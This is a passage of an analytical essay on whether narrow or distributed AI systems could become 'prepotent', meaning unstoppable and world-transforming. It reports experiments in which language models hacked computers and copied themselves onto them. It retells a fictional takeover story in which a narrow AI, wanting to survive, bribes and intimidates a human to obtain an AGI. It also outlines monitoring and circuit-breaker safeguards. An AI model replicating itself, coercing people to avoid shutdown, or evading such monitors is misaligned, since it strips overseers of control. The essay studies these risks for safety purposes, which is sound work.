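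However, a gradual withdrawal may be impossible if nobody is left who can build the substitutes. Critch and Krueger describe a risk of "human enfeeblement", in which people become mentally or physically weaker because machines do their work for them. Enfeebled people could still switch the system off, since cutting a power line takes little skill, but they might not be able to replace what it did. Cutting the power might then lead to a collapse that changed the Earth as much as the system had.

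ARCHES does not settle whether a system's "transformative impact" includes the collapse that would follow its shutdown, so it is unclear whether dependence on a system can make it prepotent. If the impact is only what the system does while it runs, people can stop it by cutting the power. If it includes the collapse, they may have no way to return the world to anything like its earlier state. On this second reading, dependence can make a system unstoppable, but only where the loss of skills and alternatives is severe. This would not cover a society that could manage without the system but would be much poorer.

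### Effects that outlast the system

The other three sources of unstoppability concern people's ability to switch off machines, but prepotence is defined by a transformation of the Earth, which an off switch may not undo. Sienicki and Sienicki note that once harmful effects have spread into other systems, stopping what caused them may prevent further damage without reversing them. Agreement can't bring back an extinct species or recall an organism that has spread through the wild, so the unanimity clause weakens this source the least of the four.

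An irreversible effect must also be large enough to make an AI prepotent. If people noticed a planetary change when it was 1% complete and switched off its cause, the damage would remain, but they would have stopped the transformation. Lasting effects can make an AI prepotent if, before people act, the change has either reached the scale the impact criterion requires or begun to sustain itself. Carbon dioxide that factories had already released, for example, would go on affecting the climate long after they closed.

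Whether an AI counts as prepotent depends on when we imagine people agreeing to stop it. Suppose that an AI runs factories whose waste accumulates harmlessly for twenty years and then sets off a change that nobody can halt. On the first day, people could still prevent the change by agreeing to close the factories, so the AI is not yet prepotent. It becomes prepotent once closing them would no longer prevent the change, even if nothing visible happens that day.

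It can also be unclear whether people are unable to stop the AI itself or something it helped create. If an AI designs a self-spreading organism and a person releases it, the organism is unstoppable even though the AI may have been off for months. Critch and Krueger raise a similar question about a system that builds a second system, which then makes the Earth unsurvivable. They leave open whether the first system "brought about" that result. They also set aside dangerous technologies that AI might help people develop, such as new weapons. If every AI that contributed to an irreversible technology counted as prepotent, the term would cover design software that somebody used once. The term fits better when the AI's own continuing work, such as running industry or managing land, causes the change.

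The most plausible case without goals combines several of these sources. An AI that runs much of the world's industry might be so useful that people would be slow to look for problems, and so widely dispersed that withdrawing it would take years. Its effects would accumulate in the meantime, and dependence and dispersal would only have to delay shutdown until those effects could no longer be reversed.

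### Whether tools would remain tools

Powerful AI without goals matters less if its owners soon turn it into something with goals. Holden Karnofsky, who later defined transformative AI, argued in the early 2010s that AI could remain a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and presents its findings, whereas an agent goes on to carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, so that even general intelligence could run in "tool mode", which would be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

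Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known reply. The "Want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build and use the tools. Gwern makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people are slow. If software takes time $m$ to prepare a decision and a person takes time $h$ to approve it, removing the person speeds up the process by a factor of

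$$\frac{m+h}{m} = 1 + \frac{h}{m}$$

The temptation to remove people from a process grows as the AI improves. If the software takes nine seconds and the person takes one, removing the person makes the process about 1.1 times as fast, which may not be worth the risk. If better software takes a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast. Gwern adds that people's approval may stop being a real check, because they lose their skills and come to trust the machine. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. As the programs improved, human choices increasingly lost games, sometimes through errors as trivial as a misplaced click.

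Gwern's argument about intelligence is that taking actions helps a system learn. A program that can choose which examples to study, or how long to work on each problem, will learn more efficiently than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions absent from those games. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to report its answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it does not account for the agent's cost or danger.

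*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives another reason that tools might become agents. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may involve letting the AI itself act, because the AI is an especially powerful resource. This would only be a recommendation, which a person would still have to act on.

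Critics of the economic argument can point to Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists as the opposing view. Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency. But *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about the danger from agents are important.

Gwern's argument about intelligence also proves less than it may seem to. Many of the actions in the essay concern a program's own learning, such as which pictures to train on or how large an adjustment to make after an error. A program could do all of this without planning anything in the outside world, and it would have no reason to avoid shutdown. Software can fall anywhere between only giving advice and pursuing a goal by any available means, and commercial pressure may push AI only part of the way toward the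 second. A company wants its delivery system to choose routes without approval, but it also wants the option to replace the system next year.

The distinction between tools and agents is hard to maintain. In an online debate, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant proposed that a tool should choose its answer without also choosing the presentation that would most influence the user. He then admitted that the more precisely he defined tools, the less sure he was that most powerful AI would be tools.

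The pressure to give AI agency is probably strongest in military use. Vermeer considers sending specialised AI to hunt down a rogue AI, and doubts that a tool with restricted agency could compete with an unrestricted opponent. But he also notes that the tool might have whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power, which could make up for the restrictions. Agency is thus one advantage among several, and the tool's owners may decide that they can win without it.

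If Gwern is broadly right, a prepotent tool may not remain a tool for long, because its owners would have the means and a strong incentive to give it more autonomy. Instrumental convergence might then add to the four sources described here, but it would not replace them. People would depend on a power grid just as much after its controller became an agent, and any irreversible effects would remain. A million agents working on separate tasks would also not necessarily form a single agent with a plan. The economy they made up might have no goal of its own, and together they could cause a transformation that none of them was trying to bring about.

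## Four kinds of narrow system tested against the definition

The most likely candidates for narrow prepotent AI are software that copies itself, models that design organisms, weapons that retaliate automatically and programs that persuade. A candidate must meet both the impact and unstoppability criteria. The effect must also be attributable to the AI itself rather than to something it produced or set off, and this distinction is sometimes unclear.

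### Self-replicating software

A population of self-copying programs grows if it gains copies faster than it loses them. Let $N$ be the number of running copies, $b$ the rate at which each one makes new copies, and $d$ the rate at which defenders remove each one. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b-d)N, \qquad N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-d)t}$$

The population grows if $b$ is greater than $d$ and dies out if it is smaller, however many copies there are at the start. Suppose that the copies would double every two days if nobody interfered. Then $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.35 a day, and to stop the growth defenders must remove at least

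$$1 - e^{-b} = 1 - 2^{-1/2} \approx 29.3\%$$

of the copies every day. If they remove 25%, the population still doubles about every twelve days. If they remove 35%, it halves about every eight days, and a million copies dwindle to one in five and a half months.

The equation does not include a limit on the number of computers. If only $K$ machines can run the software, growth slows as they fill up, and the population levels off at $K(1-d/b)$. In the same example, defenders who kept removing 15% of the copies a day would leave the software on about half of these machines.

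The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out the steps needed to replicate themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of AISI's 20 replication tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

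AISI judged these models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests were simplified, and a real replicator would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four 13% of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that AISI did not yet have evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

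Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) later tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed models to break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, had succeeded in 6% and 0%. The Claude and GPT models installed Alibaba's Qwen because they had no access to their own files. A small Qwen model that copied itself succeeded in 33% of runs. In one trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the trial.

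Each copy took about 54 minutes in the trial. If a population doubled that fast, defenders would have to remove more than half of it every hour to stop it from growing. But failed attempts would slow the growth. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6% of runs at the third step of a chain, and at that rate a population would need about twelve rounds of attempts to double.

Both calculations assume an endless supply of easy targets. Each computer in the experiment had a deliberate flaw and no layers of defence, whereas real networks often have monitoring and tools that block attacks, as Min (2026) notes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, says the world is quickly nearing the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, while a critic compares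 the test environments to "soft jelly". Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a 2025 study that argued an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can copy itself.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models that did best in Palisade's experiment. That experiment is good evidence that models can replicate against weak targets and that this ability is improving quickly. It does not measure whether models would try to replicate without instructions.

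Even software that replicated perfectly would fail the impact criterion. AISI describes consequences ranging from a minor annoyance, such as a stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. These are far smaller than humanity's total impact on the Earth. Critch and Krueger's imagined replicator consumes the planet's physical resources, which software could do only by controlling a lot of machinery.

It would probably fail the unstoppability criterion too. If everyone agreed to get rid of the software, $d$ would rise because every owner would search for copies and delete them, and $b$ would fall because owners would repair the flaws or disconnect their machines. The Qwen models also needed one or two data-centre graphics processors, which most computers don't have, so there would be relatively few machines to search. Future models may need less hardware.

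The replicators in these experiments are general-purpose language models that people set to a single task, so they are not really narrow either. Traditional computer worms are narrow, but each one relies on particular flaws and stops spreading once people repair them. A language model can look for a different flaw on each machine, which makes it harder to block, but this flexibility comes from its breadth. The spread would at least clearly be the AI's own effect, since the copies are the AI.

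### Biological design models

Organisms reproduce without computers, so a model that designed one could have physical effects that software lacks. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The viruses posed no threat to people, and the result is very far from an organism that could transform the planet. But the models are narrow in the ordinary sense, since they work with genetic sequences and can't hold a conversation or plan a journey.

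An organism can meet the impact criterion without any intelligence. Microbes called cyanobacteria filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen over two billion years ago. But that took an extremely long time, and people could respond to a newly released organism with quarantines, vaccines or other countermeasures. Nobody knows whether a designed organism could spread everywhere despite all of these countermeasures.

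Even if one could, it would be unclear whether the model that designed it was prepotent, because Critch and Krueger set aside such "hazardous deliverables" and do not specify what it means for a system to "bring about" a result.

Their description of technological autonomy separates an AI that builds prepotent systems from an AI that is prepotent itself. This suggests that building something prepotent isn't enough to make the builder prepotent, since otherwise the distinction would hardly be needed. The passage is about AI that builds AI, but the same reasoning would apply to AI that designs an organism.

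On a strict account, a model brings about a result only if its deployment leads there without a further free decision by a person. Counting everything that would not have happened without the model is far too broad, since a disaster might equally have depended on a laboratory's freezer or a textbook. The strict account excludes a design model, because somebody has to decide to make the organism and release it, but includes an automated laboratory that designs an organism, makes it and lets it escape by accident.

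One can also attribute a disaster to whoever intended it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined disasters that kill all or nearly all humans according to who intended the killing, which may be a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody. In one of its stories, a robotics company at war with governments uses its robots to develop a biological weapon, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that it keeps for its employees. The bargaining fails and most humans die. Critch and Tsimerman attribute this to the company, although machines did much of the work. It makes sense to consider intention when deciding how to prevent a disaster, but intention is a poor guide to prepotence, because an AI can be prepotent by accident.

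The stricter causal account fits the definition best, because prepotence concerns what would happen if people deployed the AI. The unanimity clause leads to the same answer, because people can all agree not to make the organism as long as it exists only as a design.

General-purpose AI makes attribution even harder, because it can help people with the work that a design model leaves to them. In AISI's tests, every leading model now answers questions about laboratory troubleshooting better than human experts. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. A disaster might therefore depend on several AI systems and several people, none of them enough to cause it alone.

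### Automated retaliation

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells two versions of a story he calls "Flash War". Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In the first version, each system responds to any apparent attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. A system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In the second, people monitor the system's output and have public orders to retaliate in the same way if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions and misinforms them, and the same war follows.

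Critch argues that it matters little whether a person or a machine takes the last step. In both versions, the war results from an arrangement in which each country deters a major threat with another major threat. He calls this arrangement a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. He accepts that one could also call the war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he thinks the countries' distrust and their lack of any way to de-escalate are just as much a part of the cause.

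A simple calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. If each country's system has a probability $p$ of starting a war by mistake in any given year, the chance of at least one such war among $n$ countries in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

Let $p$ be one in a thousand, for illustration. Two countries then have a 9.5% chance of war in fifty years. Detectors that made a tenth as many fatal mistakes would reduce this to 1%. But if nine countries adopted the original system, the chance would be 36%. Better engineering lowers $p$, and diplomacy can lower $n$ or end the arrangement.

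Automated retaliation is the clearest case of a narrow system that could meet the impact criterion. Critch stipulates that the war kills everyone, though it is debatable whether existing weapons could do so. If they could, the AI would need little ability beyond classifying signals as an attack or not, and it does even that badly in the story. A crude tripwire connected to the same weapons would be equally destructive. The example therefore shows that enormous effects do not require general intelligence, but here they depend on giving a simple system control of weapons that people had already built.

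The two versions differ under the unanimity clause, although Critch tells them to show how much they have in common. If everyone agreed that there should be no war, the people in the second version would not launch their weapons, whatever the system reported. In the first version, the weapons would launch anyway unless somebody had disconnected the system in time.

People could agree to disconnect an automatic system at any time before the false alarm, so it isn't prepotent on the day it enters service. It becomes prepotent at the false alarm if the rest of the exchange happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, and it might stay prepotent for only minutes. The builders might also have made the system hard to disable, since it would not deter an enemy who could switch it off. If even they could not disable it, it would be unstoppable long before the false alarm.

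The two cases also differ in what can be attributed to the AI. An automatic system launches the missiles that do the damage, with no human choice between the malfunction and the war. When people control the launch, the AI supplies a false report and the people decide to act on it. Nobody can recall the missiles after that, but the AI has no further role.

Wars can also be slow. Critch imagines one in which each side reluctantly keeps building deadlier robots to hunt the enemy's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. He thinks a slow war offers more chances to make peace, so extinction may be less likely than in a fast one. Critch and Tsimerman describe a war of intermediate speed, in which AI commands fleets of tens of millions of drones. Governments program the drones to attack when somebody crosses certain "red lines", and leaders tighten these rules to look tough in negotiations.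 Each automatic counterattack then crosses another line. The escalation is difficult to reverse in practice, and leaders who try look weak to their own citizens.

Under the unanimity clause, looking weak would no longer matter, but the practical difficulty would remain. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the drones keep fighting even as the people they are defending die out. But to keep going for long without human help, they would need an automated industry to supply fuel, repairs and replacements. The unstoppable system would then be the drones and the industry together, which is much more than a program for deciding when to retaliate.

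### Persuasion

AI can already change people's minds better than experts can, at least in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

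The best human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Of the people who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

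The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it tied with them.

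Differences in the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The AI seems to have outperformed the experts by producing more material, and there was no sign that it needed to understand its listeners more deeply than the experts did. But it needed many facts about ten different issues, and all the models were general-purpose, so this was not a test of narrow AI.

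The effect extended to real money, though the sums were small. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to win donations to the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

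For persuasion to make an AI prepotent, nations would have to hand over control of their resources. Even a lasting shift of a few points on a policy question falls far short of that. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test this, and people would have to agree to keep talking. A 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million adults would take nearly 12 million hours. AI could supply those hours cheaply by holding many conversations at once, but persuading everyone to take part would be much harder. The experiments used paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that, for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

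An AI could save effort by persuading only a few powerful people. But a head of government has advisers and rivals with reasons to object, and no experiment has tested whether AI could talk such a person into giving up power. Other people would also use AI to argue the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides have equally persuasive AI, power may go to the companies that build it, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. That concentration of power would be dangerous, but it would be held by people rather than by an AI.

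Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on persuasion as "weakly plausible", their term for findings that support a capability but have serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability. The evidence on whether nations would cede control is weaker still, because experiments on individual attitudes provide little information about what nations would do.

A persuader would also need another source of power to withstand unanimous opposition, so it could be prepotent only if nations had already given it something like an army of robots. It would be harder than with a design model to decide whether to attribute the results to the AI or to the people it persuaded. Persuasion works through human decisions, but manipulated decisions are not fully free. The more completely an AI controlled what people believed, the more reasonable it would be to attribute the results to the AI.

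### Less scrutiny for narrow systems

Critch and Tsimerman suggest that society may watch narrow AI less closely than AGI. In one of their stories, companies begin selling AGI in late 2026, and people are alarmed enough to develop a strong taboo against AGI doing anything that affects a person without that person's consent. AGI therefore works mostly inside special facilities. But narrow AI drives cars on public roads, posts on social media and repairs security flaws without waiting for approval, because most people assume it has no goals.

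In the story, that assumption proves wrong. A narrow AI that produces social media content has acquired a desire to survive because its developers trained it to imitate people. It sees that humans might switch it off, so it bribes and intimidates an employee of an AGI company into handing over a copy of the company's system. With that system's help it acquires general intelligence, and the two take over the internet. The story shows how light supervision of narrow AI could lead to danger, but it isn't an example of an AI that is both narrow and prepotent, because the catastrophe comes after the narrow system has become an AGI.

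It is also fiction, and nobody knows whether such a taboo would develop. But some existing rules do apply only to general-purpose AI. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks its signatories must assess. That code would not cover a system built only to detect missiles or write genomes, although other rules might.

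Companies can also come to scrutinize a particular capability less. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release. Both companies made these changes while the measured ability was improving. They may have had good reasons, since the ability to replicate would not make a model prepotent. But it could make a system with some other dangerous ability much harder to remove.

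### Verdicts

| System | Impact criterion | Unstoppability criterion | Whose effect it is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating software | Not met, unless it also controls machinery on a huge scale | Probably not met if every computer owner cooperates | The AI's, since the copies are the AI | Not prepotent |
| Biological design model | Met only through an organism far beyond any that people have designed with AI | Possibly met by the organism, but not by the model | The organism's, after people decide to make and release it | Not prepotent, though an automated laboratory might be |
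| Automated retaliation without people in the loop | Met if the weapons are destructive enough | Met from the false alarm onward, or earlier if nobody can disable the system | Shared: the AI launches the weapons, which do the damage | Prepotent in Critch's story, perhaps only for minutes |
| Automated warning with people in the loop | Met if the weapons are destructive enough | Not met before people launch the weapons | Mainly that of the people and their weapons | Not prepotent |
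| Persuasive AI | Met only if nations cede control of vast resources | Not met by persuasion alone | Disputed, because it works through manipulated human decisions | Not prepotent without another source of power |

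## When many systems count as one, and when they count as AGI

Some systems that are not prepotent alone come closer when combined. Military drones could fight for much longer if an automated industry supplied them, and a persuasive AI could keep what it had gained if it also had an army of robots. Critch and Krueger's definition allows such combinations because it counts any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system. But a definition this broad could make their claim trivial, because "all AI" would be one system, and so would all the software in the world economy. If the total effect of automation ever became vast and unstoppable, some AI system would be prepotent by definition, however ordinary its parts were.

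A prepotent collection also stays prepotent if somebody adds a pocket calculator to it. One could exclude the calculator by looking for the smallest collection that would still be prepotent, but there may be more than one. Suppose that ten similar systems are in use, and that any six of them would be enough to cause an unstoppable transformation. The number of smallest prepotent collections is then

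$$\binom{10}{6} = 210$$

All ten systems belong to some of these collections, and nothing in the definition says which six are *the* prepotent system.

### Tests of unity

Critch and Krueger offer operational separation as one way to tell several AI systems from one. Two units are separate if they run on physically or virtually separate hardware and exchange little information with each other compared with what flows among the sensors, processors and actuators inside each one. By this test, a fleet of delivery drones is many systems. The test suits engineers who have to divide work among machines, and Critch and Krueger warn that treating a fleet as one agent would hide how hard that work is to divide. But the test doesn't identify which machines cause a transformation together, because machines that exchange little information can still do great harm jointly. Critch and Krueger imagine,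 for example, separate machines that fail to coordinate and produce dangerous amounts of waste.

Causal dependence is a better guide to joint effects. By this test, machines form one system if what each does depends on what the others do. The calculator fails, and so do two cars of the same design that never meet or share data, although they belong to the same technology. A fleet of self-driving cars would probably pass. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the fleet's developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and use the results to upgrade the cars. But almost everything in a modern economy depends slightly on almost everything else, so somebody has to decide how much dependence is enough.

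The ARCHES definition of prepotence deliberately includes units that compete, so the parts of a prepotent system need not share a function. The retaliation systems in Critch's "Flash War", for example, serve opposing countries, and the danger comes from their conflict. Requiring a shared function, such as keeping the power on in the case of an electrical grid's controllers, would exclude them.

Another possible test is whether the collection persists when new parts replace the old ones. A company is still the same company after all its original staff have left. Persistence helps explain why people might be unable to stop a system, since destroying one part achieves little if another takes its place. But a traffic jam also persists while its cars change, so persistence is not enough to make a collection important.

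When assessing prepotence, it is most useful to look for the smallest collection whose parts produce the transformation by affecting one another. Several collections may still fit, but calling one prepotent is no longer trivial, because it requires explaining how the parts interact, not just naming a collection such as "all AI".

### Whether industrial civilisation is already prepotent

Industrial civilisation is a good test case because it exists and has already changed much of the planet. Its mines, power stations, ships and banks depend on one another, and it outlasts each of them. Its past effects fall just short of the impact criterion, which requires effects as large as those of everything humanity has done, including farming, but its future effects might meet it.

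However, it fails the unstoppability criterion. If everybody agreed to stop, the miners, drivers and engineers could go home, and most industry would soon halt. Stopping would do appalling harm, and extinct species would stay extinct, but a transformation that people can stop is not prepotent, even if they can't reverse it.

Industrial civilisation is also formally disqualified because the people inside it are not automated decision-making units. One could try to avoid this by redrawing the system's boundary. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, for example, counts the information technology that people in an organisation use as part of the organisation. By the same reasoning, one could count people as parts of a largely automated system, or exclude them and count only the machines. Under either definition, the effect of those people stopping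 work would be the same.

People can stop a process by refusing to work if an essential step depends on them, even if they do little of the work. If industry were 99% automated but only people could repair the power stations, they could still stop it, at least until machines learned to do the repairs. A walkout would not stop it if people did half the work but machines could immediately take over all of it. The fully automated economy that Critch and Krueger imagine would have no indispensable human workers, so people could not stop it in this way.

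### Development that nobody coordinates

Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI systems to multiply. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after somebody builds one, its creators will have reasons to sell copies, other laboratories will have reasons to imitate it, and outsiders will want some control over it. Many people may then share responsibility for the result.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" classifies the ways unsurvivable AI might come into use, first by whether a single team was primarily responsible for developing it. If not, the paper calls the case "uncoordinated development". In its example, Group A's system acquires a missing cognitive ability from Group B's open-source algorithm and becomes prepotent. Some members of each group might even foresee this but still have good commercial reasons to continue. Since nobody has tried to make the combination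 safe, the human fragility argument suggests that it would probably be deadly.

Critch and Krueger call the accumulation of such ingredients "AI pollution". To prevent it, they want trusted assessments of publicly available algorithms and hardware that consider how people or machines might combine them. This would be a very large task, since a hundred published components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Checking each component alone would miss dangers that arise only in combination.

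The comparison with pollution is imperfect because pollution usually gets worse as more of the same substance builds up, whereas Group A's system needs only one copy of the right algorithm. A thousand releases might add nothing to the danger, and the next might complete a prepotent system. In both cases, each contributor sees only a small part of the harm, and cleanup is difficult. Nobody can reliably recall code that others have copied.

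The example shows that many groups can develop a prepotent AI without planning to. It doesn't show that a prepotent AI can consist of many systems, because Group A's system might run as a single unit once it incorporates the algorithm. Conversely, one company could deliberately build a collection of thousands of separate machines.

It is also unclear when a collection that nobody launched as a whole was "deployed", since each part has its own launch date. But ARCHES also counts the moment when technology already in use becomes prepotent as a deployment event. For a collection that grows gradually, that is the last moment when a unanimous decision could have stopped the transformation, and people might identify it only years later, if at all.

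In the example of the ten systems, it makes more sense to say that the collection became prepotent when the sixth system went into use than to call the sixth system itself prepotent. Deploying the sixth made the difference, but it is no more powerful than the first five, and once all ten are running, removing any one of them leaves the collection prepotent.

### General intelligence without a single machine

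A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a collection of AI systems able to transform the world against everyone's will is AGI under another name. The definitions support this objection. AGI has to be a single AI system, but if any collection of systems counts as a single system, a collection with the necessary abilities is AGI. It isn't fair to use a wide meaning of "system" to call a collection prepotent and a narrow one to deny that it is AGI.

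Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) illustrates the difficulty. He reasons that advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the AI research tasks that machines can't yet do, and that this will speed up further advances. The improvement happens across the whole research process, so no machine has to rewrite itself. The process produces services with limited jobs. A translation service, for example, might draw on a deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but only to translate texts. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when the existing ones can't do a job.

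The ability to develop new services makes the whole collection general. As Drexler put it in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI. In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said he avoids the term AGI because people use it to mean an agent, and a base of technology is not inherently an agent. He therefore denies that general intelligence requires a single agent, but not that the collection has it.

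Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents need not act like a single rational agent with its own goal, but he thinks the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study. In a later retrospective, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he judged that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had expected.

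Bostrom's "collective superintelligence" is general too, because he defines superintelligence as broad, and dividing it among many members doesn't make it narrow. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, he distinguishes collective superintelligence from speed and quality superintelligence, and reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group.

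### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent account of general intelligence in a collection of systems. It proposes that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI on its own. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the parts. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

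A simple calculation shows how a patchwork could pass a test of general intelligence that all its members fail. Suppose that ten specialists each score 100% on one of ten abilities and 10% on the other nine, so that each averages 19%. If the collection sends each task to the right specialist with probability $r$, and otherwise to a wrong one, its expected score in percent is

$$100r + 10(1-r) = 10 + 90r$$

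Perfect routing gives 100%, and routing that is right 90% of the time gives 91%. Routing errors matter more in long tasks. If a task needs ten successive handovers and each has a 90% chance of going to the right specialist, all ten will go to the right one only 35% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication protocols could drive general capability as much as better individual agents do, because they let agents find and use one another's skills. General capability might emerge gradually, or a better program for distributing tasks might bring it about suddenly. It might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy skills from each other in a market.

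Their main economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists where those are good enough. They also argued that no single model had close to all the abilities AGI requires, and noted that most could not reliably complete software tasks that take people three hours. This second argument has weakened. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models improve, a patchwork becomes less likely to reach general intelligence before any of them does, although cheap specialists may still handle most tasks.

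Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a collection of AI systems might be organised. It might be a group agent, like a company, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. Or it might resemble a financial market, where prices combine the knowledge of participants who pursue their own interests. A group agent could have its own instrumental reasons to resist shutdown, even if none of its members did. A market could solve a wide range of problems without any overall aim, so it would be general without being an agent.

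A patchwork might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people for narrow or physical tasks. If it had no substitute for those people, it would not be prepotent, because they could stop it by refusing to work.

### Recognising and controlling a patchwork

Nobody could detect a patchwork AGI by testing its members one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and might be forming an "intelligence core". A patchwork AGI may not emerge at a clear moment, in which case the rate of growth would be more informative than any threshold.

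They propose four layers of safeguards. The first is a controlled market, separated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure except through monitored channels. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly became much more frequent. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before doing high-risk work, it would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. The second layer sets minimum standards for individual agents. Overseers must be able to interrupt an agent and trace whatever it has delegated to others. The third is monitoring and human oversight, with some trigger thresholds kept secret so that agents can't stay just below them. The fourth adds outside rules on matters such as liability, insurance and the accumulation of computing power.

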